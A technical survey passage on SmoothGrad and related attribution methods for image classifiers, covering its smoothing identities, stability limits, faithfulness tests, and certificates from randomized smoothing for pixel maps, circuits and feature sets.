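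The identity also requires a signed average. Some implementations take absolute values before averaging, so their result is not the gradient of the smoothed score. In the ripple example, the signed average is about 1 and the average absolute slope is about 6.4.

### Two limits on the smoothed gradient

Smoothing limits both the length of the gradient and how fast it can change, provided that the score stays between 0 and 1. Both limits start from a second formula for the smoothed gradient. Write f_σ(x) as an integral of f(z) times the bell-curve density centred on x. Moving x changes only the density, so the derivative acts on the density and not on f:

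∇f_σ(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ²

Choose any direction u of length 1 and let Z be the noise in that direction divided by σ, which makes Z a standard bell-curve variable. The slope of f_σ in direction u is then

E[Z f(x + ε)]/σ

To make this as large as possible, f should be 1 wherever Z is positive and 0 wherever Z is negative. The expected value becomes 1/√(2π), or 0.399. Since u can point along the gradient itself, the gradient's length is at most

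0.40/σ

As with the voting classifier, the worst case is a base model with a flat boundary, but here the boundary passes through x.

Differentiating once more gives the curvature of f_σ in direction u:

E[(Z² − 1) f(x + ε)]/σ²

This is largest when f is 1 wherever |Z| exceeds 1 and 0 elsewhere. The expected value is then twice the bell-curve density at 1, or 0.484. Swapping the ones and zeros gives −0.484. The largest curvature in any direction limits how fast the whole gradient can change, so adding up the changes along a straight line from x to x + δ gives

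‖∇f_σ(x + δ) − ∇f_σ(x)‖ ≤ 0.48‖δ‖/σ²

Wang and colleagues prove a looser limit, with 2F in place of 0.48, where F is the largest absolute score. For a probability, F is 1, so their limit is about four times as large.

These limits hold for every base model and every change δ, but they rule out very little at the usual settings. With σ = 0.15, the gradient's length is at most 2.7, so two gradients differ by at most 5.3. The second limit improves on that only when ‖δ‖ is below 0.25, and the one-level brightening from the previous section is about six times that long.

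The limits also apply to absolute changes, but software usually rescales a map before displaying it. Where the smoothed score is 0.99, the slope limit from the previous section caps the gradient at 0.027/σ, or 0.18. Once ‖δ‖ reaches 0.01, the general limit alone allows a change as large as the whole map.

SmoothGrad is more stable in practice than the limits guarantee. Wang and colleagues searched for image changes that would distort an explanation without changing the predicted class, altering each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels. SmoothGrad resisted these attacks better than the raw gradient on most of their measures. On an ImageNet photograph, such a change can have a length of 24, about a hundred times the largest change for which the second limit is informative. The limit therefore does not guarantee these results, which depend on how strong the attacks were. A modified method,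 Sparsified SmoothGrad, has its own certificate.

### Logits and averages of fifty draws

Neither limit applies to logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities, because logits have no upper or lower bound. If f(x) = cx, the smoothed slope is c at every noise level, and c can be arbitrarily large. If f(x) = cx²/2, the smoothed slope is cx, so changing x by δ changes the slope by cδ, however large σ is.

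People often run SmoothGrad on logits anyway. Smilkov and colleagues did so when they tested whether the maps could distinguish a cat from a dog in the same photograph, and Ye and Farnia analyse logits throughout. Using probabilities restores the limits but changes what the maps explain, since a class's probability can rise only because another class's logit fell.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves a weaker result for cases where the base gradient's length is at most G. The smoothed gradient then changes at a rate of at most a constant times G/σ, regardless of the number of features. This result applies to logits, but G is the network's steepest slope at any input, which can be very large for a deep network.

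The limits also apply only to the expected map, and the average of 50 draws that a user sees can exceed them. Suppose a probability depends on one number and rises linearly from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 0.01σ centred on x. The expected map is 0.40/σ. About 82 percent of the time, none of the 50 draws lands in that interval and the computed map is zero. If exactly one does, the computed map is 2/σ, five times the limit.

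Fixing the random draws makes the map repeatable but does not restore the second limit. A ReLU network's gradient can jump at the borders between its linear regions, and an average of 50 such gradients still jumps. An attacker who knows the draws can look for a tiny change to the input that moves several of the noisy copies across a border at once.

If the base gradient is never longer than G, the typical sampling error with n draws is at most G/√n, or about G/7 for 50 draws. *Towards the Unification* shows that a number of draws proportional to (G/e)² times the logarithm of the number of features is enough to come within a distance e of the expected map with high probability.

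### The same map from a linear fit

LIME is a popular explanation method that doesn't need gradients. It alters an input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them, usually a weighted sum of the features. *Towards the Unification* studies a variant called C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. With unlimited noise samples, C-LIME and SmoothGrad return the same explanation.

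The second formula for the smoothed gradient shows why. In a least-squares fit with independent features, each slope is the covariance between the feature and the output, divided by the feature's variance. For Gaussian noise, the i-th slope is E[εᵢ f(x + ε)]/σ², the i-th entry of the smoothed gradient.

So anyone who can query a model can estimate the map without access to the model's internals. The result also means that SmoothGrad describes the base model in a limited sense, because its map contains the slopes of the best linear fit to that model's outputs on noisy copies of the input, though even the best linear fit may be poor. The equivalence does not extend to the standard version of LIME, which also groups feature values into bins, weights the samples by distance and may keep only a few features.

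C-LIME does not use gradients, but the sample size it needs in theory contains an extra factor equal to the number of features. In experiments, C-LIME and SmoothGrad agreed after about 100 draws, far fewer than the theory requires, and SmoothGrad's maps became steady at around 200. Those experiments used small networks on tables with 2 to 15 features, whereas a photograph can have 150,528 values. The stability test compared each input with ten random neighbours and took the largest difference, so it did not test changes chosen by an attacker.

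### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, argued that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They expanded the average as a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. The expansion consisted of the raw gradient plus higher derivatives multiplied by powers of σ, and they found no term that corresponded to smoothing.

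The smoothing comes from the sum of the series, not from any one term. For a ripple cos(kx), the series multiplies the ripple by

1 − v + v²/2 − v³/6 + …, where v = k²σ²/2

This is the series for exp(−v), the damping factor from the worked example. There v was 4.5, so the running total goes 1, −3.5, 6.6, −8.6 and so on before settling at 0.011. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes SmoothGrad as a sampling estimate of a convolution, which is a weighted average of the gradient over the surrounding inputs. Such an average is continuous even where the original function jumps.

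The Taylor series also works poorly for ReLU networks. The noisy copies land in other linear pieces, which have different gradients, but the series implies that noise has no effect because all the higher derivatives are zero inside a linear piece.

Seo's group were right that the map contains more than a denoised gradient. For example, the function x³ has zero slope at zero, but its smoothed slope there is 3σ². SmoothGrad therefore gives x a positive score, and doubling σ quadruples it.

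### The choice of σ

Each noise level σ emphasizes features of a different scale. A ripple of height a and rate k contributes ak·exp(−k²σ²/2) to the smoothed slope. Slow ripples contribute little because they are never steep, and fast ones because averaging cancels them out. The contribution is largest at k = 1/σ. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe this as a band-pass filter, which lets through only a range of frequencies. They prove that a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients can give contradictory explanations at different values of σ.

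The signed version can do so within the recommended range. Suppose a score depends on two pixels, and that the current image sits at zero for both:

f = sin(x₁) + 0.2·sin(10x₂)

| Noise level | Score for pixel 1 | Score for pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| σ = 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

Pixel 2 matters more at σ = 0.1, but pixel 1 matters more at σ = 0.2. Each map is correct for its own smoothed model, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. A person who tries several settings and keeps the map that looks most sensible is choosing an explanation that fits their expectations.

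Mehrpanah's group propose two remedies. One is to choose the σ whose filter best matches the frequencies present in the network, which extracts the most information, whether or not a person would find it relevant. The other is to combine maps from several noise levels. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions and that researchers should report the noise distribution along with the map. Publishing maps at several noise levels would be better still, because readers could see whether the ranking holds across them.

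### What cancels in the average

Averaging signed gradients can also hide a feature that matters. If the score is 1 − x² and the image has x = 0, any change to x lowers the score. The slopes on the two sides have opposite signs and cancel, so SmoothGrad gives the feature an attribution of zero at every noise level.

Averaging squared gradients avoids the cancellation, because the mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. In the example, the squared version gives 4σ². Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prefer it for this reason, and it also did better in their pixel-removal tests. However, a steady slope and an erratic one can now give the same value. VarGrad, a related method, reports only the variance of the gradients. An overseer would learn most from seeing both the signed average and the variance, which can be computed from the same 50 gradients.

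### Noise outside the pixel range, and noise in the weights

Adding noise to a nearly black pixel often produces a value darker than black, which is outside the valid range. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) added noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with σ at 20 percent of the pixel range. They found that 12.62 percent of all noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range, with some in every photograph. They attribute much of the visual noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these values.

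AdaptGrad, an alternative to SmoothGrad, gives each pixel its own σ. With the recommended setting, σ is the pixel's distance from the nearer end of the valid range divided by 2.24, so at least 95 percent of its noisy values stay within that range. A mid-grey pixel receives noise with a σ of 0.22, and a black or white pixel receives none.

The gradient identity holds even for invalid pixel values, because a network computes a score for any list of numbers. The objection is that the network never learned from such inputs, so its behavior on them may not be relevant. AdaptGrad solves only part of this problem, because a heavily speckled photograph is unlike the training images even when every pixel value is valid.

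Some of the theory also does not apply to AdaptGrad. Its noise level depends on the image, so its map is not the gradient of any one smoothed score across images. As σ approaches zero for a pixel, both stability limits grow without bound in that pixel's direction. Two of the four measures in its evaluation, the map's sparseness and entropy, describe how the map looks rather than whether it is faithful.

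Bykov and colleagues proposed NoiseGrad, which multiplies the network's parameters by random factors close to 1 and leaves the image unchanged. FusionGrad adds noise to both the parameters and the image. By the same argument as before, NoiseGrad's expected map is the gradient of a score averaged over many slightly altered networks, none of which is the deployed one. The two stability limits require noise in the input, so they do not apply to NoiseGrad. Zhou and colleagues report that NoiseGrad takes much more computation without producing substantially clearer maps.

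### Whether the cleaner map is more faithful

People can trust a clean map even when it is wrong. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, cites studies in which people tended to believe an algorithm was correct even when its explanation was wrong or random. The original case for SmoothGrad rested on visual appeal, so later researchers looked for tests that do not depend on visual judgment.

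Adebayo and colleagues introduced the best-known of these tests in 2018. One replaces a trained network's parameters with random ones and checks whether the map changes. Another retrains the network on shuffled labels. A map that looks the same after either change cannot explain what the network learned. *Towards the Unification* cites these tests as evidence that SmoothGrad's maps may be unfaithful.

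The gradient identity is a partial reply, because the expected map is computed from the network's own score and so generally changes when the parameters change. The way the map is displayed can weaken that dependence. Smilkov and colleagues note that multiplying a map by the image can create an edge where the underlying map has none, and such an edge would survive any change to the network. Passing these tests is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can depend on the parameters and still misdescribe the decision.

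Other tests hide the pixels ranked highest and measure how far the network's score falls. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* and other recent work report that the results depend on the test's settings. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), these include how many pixels the test removes at a time and what replaces them. The same paper describes a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that removes the top-ranked features and retrains the network. Several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking on this benchmark.

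In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) measured how much fine detail SmoothGrad removes. They used the average spatial frequency of a map, which is higher for grainier maps. The figures below are averages over 1,000 images, on the paper's own scale. The first two networks classify a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the other two classify the full set.

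| Network | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLU units | 0.390 | 0.286 |
| The same design with smoother units | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| ResNet-50, a standard image network | 0.263 | 0.247 |
| Vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.221 |

SmoothGrad departed further from the raw gradient than any of the other five methods tested on the first network, but it changed almost nothing for the transformer. The paper treats the size of this departure as a measure of unfaithfulness, but a large departure shows only that detail was lost, not that the detail mattered to the decision. The paper's theoretical result is more informative because it shows that, for images, graininess in the gradient reflects sharp changes in the network's own function. The graininess is therefore a real feature of how the network responds to tiny changes.

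*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether those responses reflect anything the network has usefully learned. The answer may depend on what the map is for. Ye and Farnia trained networks on separate halves of ImageNet and found that SmoothGrad made the networks' maps more alike but also moved them further from the raw gradients. They suggest that someone who wants to know why one network misclassified an image needs a map that is faithful to that network. Smoothing helps a scientist looking for signs of a disease in medical scans, who needs results that do not depend on one training run.

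Smoothing may also make a map a better guide to the decision itself. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) argue that a good explanation points straight across the nearest decision boundary. They prove that, for one-layer networks, the smoothed gradient at an image is close to the smoothed gradient at the nearest adversarial example. For probabilities, the second stability limit gives a similar result for any network. If the boundary is at distance r, the two gradients differ by at most 0.48r/σ². However, this is the smoothed model's boundary, which may not be in the same place as the base model's.

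A smooth explanation can describe the deployed model if that model is itself smooth. One way to achieve this is to deploy the smoothed score, so that SmoothGrad explains the model in use, but this requires many runs per prediction. The other is to train a smoother network. In the table, the raw gradient of the network with smoother units is less grainy than the SmoothGrad map of the ReLU network. This raw gradient describes exactly the model that makes the decision and requires only one gradient computation.

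## Attribution maps with certificates against small image changes

An attacker can change an attribution map drastically without changing the prediction it explains. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for faint changes to a photograph that kept the predicted class but changed the map as much as possible. One attack lowered the scores of the highest-ranked pixels, another shifted the map's centre of mass, and a third raised the scores in a region chosen in advance. In their examples, changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 left the photograph looking the same but moved the map's bright areas off the object. They worried about doctors using such maps to decide where to take a biopsy.

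Making a classifier's predictions robust does little to protect its attribution maps. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples and then attacked its maps. On average, 58.5 percent of the pixels ranked in the top quarter by importance stayed there, compared with 57.3 percent for an ordinary classifier. Two unrelated maps would share 25 percent.

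### Counting the top pixels that survive

Levine and colleagues proposed the first of several certificates for attribution maps. They prove a lower bound on how many of a map's K highest-ranked entries remain in the top K after any change to the image of length at most ρ. They use ranks because absolute values mean little once software has rescaled a map.

The proof needs scores between 0 and 1. At each noisy copy of the image, one takes the absolute value of every gradient entry and divides by the largest. Averaging over the copies gives each entry i a smoothed score hᵢ. The slope limit behind the classifier certificate then applies to each entry, so a change of length ρ can move Φ⁻¹(hᵢ) by at most ρ/σ. One entry may fall by that much while another rises by as much. Entry i is therefore sure to stay at or above entry j if

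Φ⁻¹(hᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(hⱼ) ≥ 2ρ/σ

A counting argument extends this from pairs to the whole top group. Let K be 100, and suppose the 80th highest entry exceeds the 120th by the required gap. Then at least 80 of the top 100 entries stay in the top 100. If an entry originally ranked 121 or lower moves into the top 100, the original top 80 must all stay there too, because none of them can fall below it. Otherwise, only the 20 entries ranked 101 to 120 can move in, so they displace at most 20 of the original 100.

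### Why ordinary SmoothGrad gets no useful certificate

Sampling error is the first obstacle. For a map with n entries and q noisy copies, Levine and colleagues allow each average an error of

c = √(ln(2n/(1 − p))/(2q))

where p is the probability that every entry is within its allowance at once. For the 150,528 entries of an ImageNet photograph, with p = 0.95 and SmoothGrad's usual 50 draws, c is 0.395 on a scale of 1. The proof subtracts c from the higher entry and adds it to the lower one, so two entries must differ by at least 0.79 before any guarantee is possible. With 8,192 draws, c falls to 0.031 and the minimum gap to 0.062.

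Even then the certificates were close to useless. Scores are divided by the largest entry, and a few entries are so extreme that most scores end up near zero. An entry scoring below 0.062 cannot be guaranteed to rank above any other entry, even one that scores zero. For a version that averages squared gradients, the best certificate covered 0.023 percent of the top fifth, or about 7 of its 30,106 entries.

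Sparsified SmoothGrad, the remedy Levine and colleagues propose, sets the largest entries of each noisy map, say the top tenth, to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. An entry's average is then the share of noisy copies in which it ranks in the top tenth, regardless of how far it exceeds the cut-off. Entries that rank highly in nearly every copy score close to 1, and the scores spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.2, ρ = 0.03 and 8,192 draws, an entry that makes the top tenth in 90 percent of copies is sure to stay above every entry that makes it in 76 percent or fewer.

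A relaxed variant, which sets only the lowest entries to zero and keeps the intermediate values, helps locate the cause. It certified almost nothing until Levine and colleagues also capped the top 1 percent of entries at one, and then it did nearly as well as the full cut. SmoothGrad's display step uses the same cap.

The cut also gives a guarantee for single entries. If an entry ranks in the top tenth in at least half of the noisy copies, its average is at least 0.5. Each noisy map contains the same number of ones, so the averages over all entries add up to a tenth of n, which limits how many entries can score higher. At the settings above, such an entry is sure to stay in the top 31 percent.

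The certified map records how often each entry ranks highly in the base model's gradient at noisy images near the original, so it can no longer be read as the gradient of the smoothed score.

A missing certificate is also only weak evidence that an attribution map is unstable. In attacks on CIFAR-10 images, the relaxed variant was much more robust than ordinary SmoothGrad, but no more robust than the squared version, which has almost no certificate on ImageNet. The cut mainly increased how much robustness Levine and colleagues could prove.

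### Uniform noise and cosine similarity

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, tried to avoid the cut. They sample points evenly from a ball of radius r around the image and average the attribution maps at those points. They compare the smoothed maps before and after an image change using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

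Their argument starts from the overlap between the ball around the original image and the ball around the altered one. Both averages include the overlap, so the two smoothed maps can differ only because of the parts outside it. If no base map is longer than M, the difference between the smoothed maps has a length of at most a, where a is M times the volume outside the overlap divided by the volume of one ball. Writing H for the length of the original smoothed map, they conclude that the cosine similarity is at least

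H/√(H² + a²)

The bound does not follow, because it assumes that the worst difference is at right angles to the original map. A difference that also points partly backwards can turn the map further from its original direction. The correct limit is √(1 − a²/H²) when a is less than H. When a is greater than H, the altered map can point the opposite way, so there is no useful limit.

One counterexample is a base map that equals a fixed map v in the part of the first ball outside the overlap, −v in the part of the second ball outside the overlap, and zero in the overlap. The two smoothed maps are then opposites, so their cosine similarity is −1, which is below the formula's guaranteed minimum of 0.45.

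The error removes the guarantee from the paper's main results, because any stated bound below 0.71 means that a is greater than H. The stated bounds run from 0.17 to 0.30 for ImageNet and from 0.30 to 0.64 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Higher bounds are weakened but still hold, with 0.9 becoming 0.87 and 0.8 becoming 0.66. ImageNet inputs also have 150,528 dimensions, and in that many dimensions two balls of radius 3.5 whose centres are 0.5 apart share practically none of their volume, so the overlap does nothing to keep the maps similar.

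Wang and Kong attacked 200,000 images at each setting on MNIST and found no violation, though this doesn't prove that none exist. Their attacks on integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the image, are a better guide to what uniform smoothing achieves. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, smoothing raised the share of top pixels that stayed on top after an attack from 47 to 53 percent. On two networks already trained for robustness, it lowered that share from 71 to 67 percent and from 68 to 65 percent.

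### A separate vote for each pixel

Unlike an overlap count, pixel-level certificates show which pixels are safe. Their mathematics comes from segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image as road, car, sky and so on. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) faced two problems when they extended the voting classifier to this task in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*. If the certificate must cover every pixel, one unstable pixel is enough to prevent it. And if each pixel has a small risk of a false certificate, the risks add up over tens of thousands of pixels.

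They solved the first problem by letting individual pixels abstain. A pixel receives a label only if the label's vote share exceeds a threshold τ, and every pixel that passes gets the same radius:

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

For the second problem, they tightened the statistical test so that the chance of any false certificate in the image stays below a chosen α. The simplest such rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of pixels. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses this rule to decide which pixels to abstain on.

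In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) turn attribution into a segmentation task with two labels. They compute a map for each noisy copy of the image and label the top K percent of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant". They then take a separate vote for each pixel over the noisy copies. The procedure works with any attribution method because it uses only the finished maps.

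Their usual settings are σ = 0.15, τ = 0.75, α = 0.001 and 100 noisy copies. The radius is then 0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels and K = 30, a pixel that lands in the top 30 percent in 97 of the 100 maps is certified as important. If its true share were only 75 percent, it would reach 97 maps or more about twice in a billion trials, and the Bonferroni rule for 50,176 pixels allows about 20 in a billion. A pixel that reaches only 95 maps is not certified, because a true share of 75 percent would produce 95 or more about 117 times in a billion.

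| Votes for "important" out of 100 | If this were the only pixel | With the correction for all 50,176 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | Important | Important |
| 90 | Important | Abstains |
| 50 | Abstains | Abstains |
| 3 | Unimportant | Unimportant |

The cut-off is 89 votes for a pixel tested alone and 96 for a whole photograph. A pixel with 100 votes gets the same radius as one with 96.

A larger τ gives a larger radius but needs more draws. When Anani's group raised τ to 0.95, every method's certified share fell to zero because 100 draws were too few. A pixel with a true share of 95 percent would win all 100 votes 0.6 percent of the time, more than α allows even for one pixel. A unanimous vote over 346 copies would be enough for a whole photograph.

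### Twelve methods on five networks

Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, four convolutional and one a vision transformer. They ran two of the methods only on the convolutional networks because those methods do not extend easily to the transformer. The test images were 100 photographs that two of the networks had classified with high confidence. They computed each map both at the input, where every pixel has its own score, and at the final spatial layer, where the map is coarse and must be enlarged to the size of the photograph.

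They used three measures. The certified share is the fraction of pixels that receive either label. For localisation, they joined four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, asked for an explanation of one class, and measured what share of the pixels certified as important lay in that class's quarter. A random map scores 25 percent. For faithfulness, they deleted the pixels certified as important, highest-ranked first, and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell.

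The table below gives results for attribution methods on ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. RISE hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards through the network, dividing it among the units in each layer. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that keeps only positive values, and Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the activity in the final layer.

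| Method and layer | Certified share | Localisation | Confidence after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, input | Highest at this layer | Nearly perfect at K = 10 | Steep fall |
| LRP, input | Second highest | Nearly perfect at K = 10 | Steep fall |
| Raw gradient, input | Nearly zero | Highest at R = 0.10 | – |
| Grad-CAM, input | Low | About random or worse | Smallest fall |
| Grad-CAM, final layer | Higher than at the input | Nearly perfect at K = 10 | – |
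| Raw gradient and guided backpropagation, final layer | Highest at this layer | About random | Steep fall |

RISE and LRP did well on all three measures at the input, and RISE also did well on the transformer. The raw gradient's high localisation score is less impressive because it covers only the few pixels that did not abstain.

Stabilizing the best method, RISE, takes a lot of computation. RISE runs the network on 6,000 masked images to make one map, so a vote over 100 noisy copies takes 600,000 runs per photograph. A gradient method needs about 100 gradient computations for the same vote.

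### Stable maps that explain nothing

An attribution method that returned the same map for every image would be certified everywhere, just as a classifier that always returned the same class would be. The map would still contain no information about the network.

The final-layer results come close to this case. On ResNet-18, the raw gradient and guided backpropagation produce an almost constant grid pattern there, which Anani and colleagues attribute to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. These maps had the highest certified shares but located the right photograph no better than chance. They also did well on the deletion test, probably because removing pixels in a grid disrupts any prediction. Of the three measures, only localisation gave a poor score to these maps, which contain almost no information.

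A method that shuffles its ranking at random for every noisy copy can also receive certificates when K is small. With K = 5, each pixel lands in the bottom 95 percent in 95 percent of copies. With 100 copies, about 44 percent of the pixels would reach 96 votes and be labeled "unimportant", and with enough copies nearly all of them would. At K = 50, the same method would receive no certificates. The certified share is therefore hard to interpret without a separate count of the pixels certified as important, which the charts in the 2025 paper show.

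### Which map the certificate covers, and how far

The certificate covers the voted map, and the procedure never computes the base map for the unaltered image. A pixel could rank near the bottom of that map, rank highly in the maps for 97 of 100 noisy copies, and be certified as important. Someone who wants to explain the deployed network's decision should also compute the base map for the unaltered image and count how many certified pixels have a different label in it. Levine and colleagues mention a method by Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that does certify the base map. It measures the distance from the image to the edge of the surrounding region where a ReLU network is linear, and the raw gradient map stays identical within that distance.

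Even the voted map can change within the radius. As with the voting classifier, an attacker can make a certified pixel abstain, here by pushing its majority below the 75 percent needed for a label. For example, a pixel with a true share of 95 percent can fall to 83 percent after a change of length 0.10, and it would then reach 96 votes out of 100 about once in 10,000 runs. Both Fischer and colleagues and Anani's group nevertheless state their theorem as though the label could not change. An attacker may also turn an abstaining pixel into an important one. But the attacker can't reverse the majority at a certified pixel, apart from the 0.1 percent chance of a sampling error.

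The radius is very small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a length of 0.10 allows a change of one level out of 255 in about 670 of the photograph's 150,528 values. Levine's experiments used an even smaller length, 0.03. Rounding an image to whole brightness levels typically changes it by a length of 0.44, which is outside the guarantee. The 2017 attacks changed values by up to 8 levels, which can produce a length of 12. To cover such changes with τ = 0.75, σ would have to be 18 times the full range from black to white.

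### What the abstaining pixels show

An averaged map can give the same middling score to a pixel that gets that score in every noisy copy of the image and to a pixel that alternates between the top and bottom of the ranking.

Certified maps at several values of K can distinguish a steady pixel from an erratic one. In this example, the steady pixel always ranks between the top 28 percent and the top 32 percent. The erratic pixel is in the top 1 percent in half of the copies and in the bottom half of the ranking in the others.

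| Pixel | K = 10 | K = 30 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Unimportant | Abstains | Important |
| Erratic | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains |

At K = 30 alone, the two pixels look the same, because a pixel also abstains when it is close to the cut-off. Anani and colleagues overlay maps for several values of K to show a hierarchy of importance, and the same overlay can reveal pixels that abstain at every value. In segmentation, Fischer and colleagues found that abstaining pixels cluster at class boundaries, as a user would expect. In an explanation, a patch of abstaining pixels in the middle of an object would be more worrying.

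Some pixels abstain only because there are too few draws. A pixel with a true share of 90 percent is well above the 75 percent threshold, but it gets the required 96 votes out of 100 only about 2 percent of the time. With 1,000 draws, an observed share of about 82 percent would be enough. Repeating the procedure with more draws distinguishes these pixels from unstable ones.

### From pixels to circuits

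*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, applies the per-component vote to a different kind of explanation, the circuit. A circuit is a small part of a network that is meant to account for one behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. Researchers find it by running the network on a set of examples and keeping the parts that matter most, and the result can change when a few examples change. The method repeats this search 1,000 times, each time with examples deleted at random, and takes a vote across the runs on whether each neuron or connection belongs to the circuit. It abstains when the vote is close and leaves that part out.

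The certified radius here is the number of examples added, removed or replaced. In the main image experiments, each example has a 60 percent chance of deletion and the vote threshold is 95 percent. Changing one example can affect the search result only when the random deletion keeps that example, which happens 40 percent of the time. A vote of 95 percent can therefore fall to 55 percent at worst, which is still a majority. Changing two examples could lower it by 64 points, so the radius is one. Larger example sets tolerate more deletion and allow radii of up to 59. As with pixels, certified parts may still start to abstain after a change, and abstaining parts may enter the circuit, so the claim that the circuit "provably remains unchanged" is too strong.

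The certified circuits were smaller and more accurate. On ImageNet, with the larger network ResNet-101, they kept 34 percent of the neurons and classified 95 percent of images correctly, while the uncertified circuits kept 70 percent of the neurons and classified 83 percent of images correctly. Storing intermediate results kept the computing time to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

These accuracy figures can be misleading, however, because the test runs each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score for crocodiles. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full network was right 7 percent of the time and the certified circuits 94 percent. Anani and colleagues interpret the gain as evidence that the circuits capture the concept better. But such a large difference in accuracy also means that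 the circuits poorly describe how the network behaves on these images.

The parts that abstained may be the most informative for an overseer. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while the abstaining ones responded mostly to hands and wrists. Removing the abstaining neurons raised the circuit's accuracy by 26 percent, but the deployed network still contains them and may rely on a wrist to recognise a watch. The list of neurons that the certified circuit leaves out is a good place for an auditor to start looking for such shortcuts.

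## Explanations tested by adding and hiding features

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a photograph to show how fragile a list of important features can be. A Vision Transformer, a common type of image network, classifies the photograph as a loggerhead sea turtle. LIME selects the patches that matter most, and the network still predicts "sea turtle" when every other patch is blacked out. But restoring three more patches changes the prediction to "coral reef".

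Certified pixel maps protect an explanation against changes to the image. The test here keeps the image fixed and varies how much of it the network receives. The explanation is a set of features that should be enough to produce the prediction. If they are enough, adding a few more should not change the prediction.

### Sufficient and stable sets

To test a set of features, one sets all the others to zero and runs the model. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, call a set consistent if the model gives the same answer as on the full input, and stable if the answer also stays the same no matter which other features are revealed. One of their examples uses SHAP, a method that scores each feature by its average contribution across many combinations of features. The model classified the top-scoring quarter of a goldfish photograph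 as "goldfish" with 96 percent confidence. Revealing one more patch of 28 × 28 pixels changed the answer to "axolotl" with 55 percent confidence.

Full stability is impractical to check. If an explanation selects 49 of a photograph's 196 patches, there are 2¹⁴⁷ ways to choose which of the other 147 to reveal. Xue and colleagues therefore limit the number of changes to a radius r. They define one version of the property for revealing up to r more features, starting from the explanation, and another for hiding up to r unselected features, starting from the full image. Jin and colleagues study only additions, and call an explanation hard stable at radius r if adding up to r features never changes the answer.

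A high stability score is not enough to establish that an explanation is good, for two reasons. First, the whole image is always a stable explanation of itself, so a comparison between methods is fair only if their sets are the same size. Second, hard stability compares the network's answer after features are added with its answer on the selected features, not with its answer on the full image. If the network answers "coral reef" on the selected features and keeps giving that answer when features are added, the set is perfectly stable, even if the network classifies the full photograph as a turtle. A stability score therefore needs to be reported with a check that the network gives the same answer on the selected features as on the full image.

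### A certificate from random masking

Xue and colleagues obtain a certificate by smoothing the model with random masks, a method they call multiplicative smoothing. Each mask keeps each feature with probability λ, the retention rate, and otherwise sets it to zero. The smoothed model returns the base model's class probabilities averaged over the masks. Randomly deleting words can protect safety filters in a similar way.

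The proof is short. Take the explanation and the same explanation with r features added, and apply the same random mask to both. The two masked inputs differ only if the mask keeps at least one of the added features, which happens with probability at most rλ. Each class probability lies between 0 and 1, so its average can move by at most rλ. In other words, the smoothed model is Lipschitz with constant λ per feature, whatever the base model. The leading class can fall by rλ while the runner-up rises by the same amount, so the answer is safe up to

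r = (gA − gB)/(2λ)

where gA and gB are the smoothed probabilities of the top two classes on the explanation. If the smoothed model gives "turtle" 0.7 and "reef" 0.1 with λ = 1/8, the radius is 2.4, so any two patches can be added safely. For the version that hides features, gA and gB come from the full image instead. Those radii tend to be larger, because the model is more confident when it receives more of the image.

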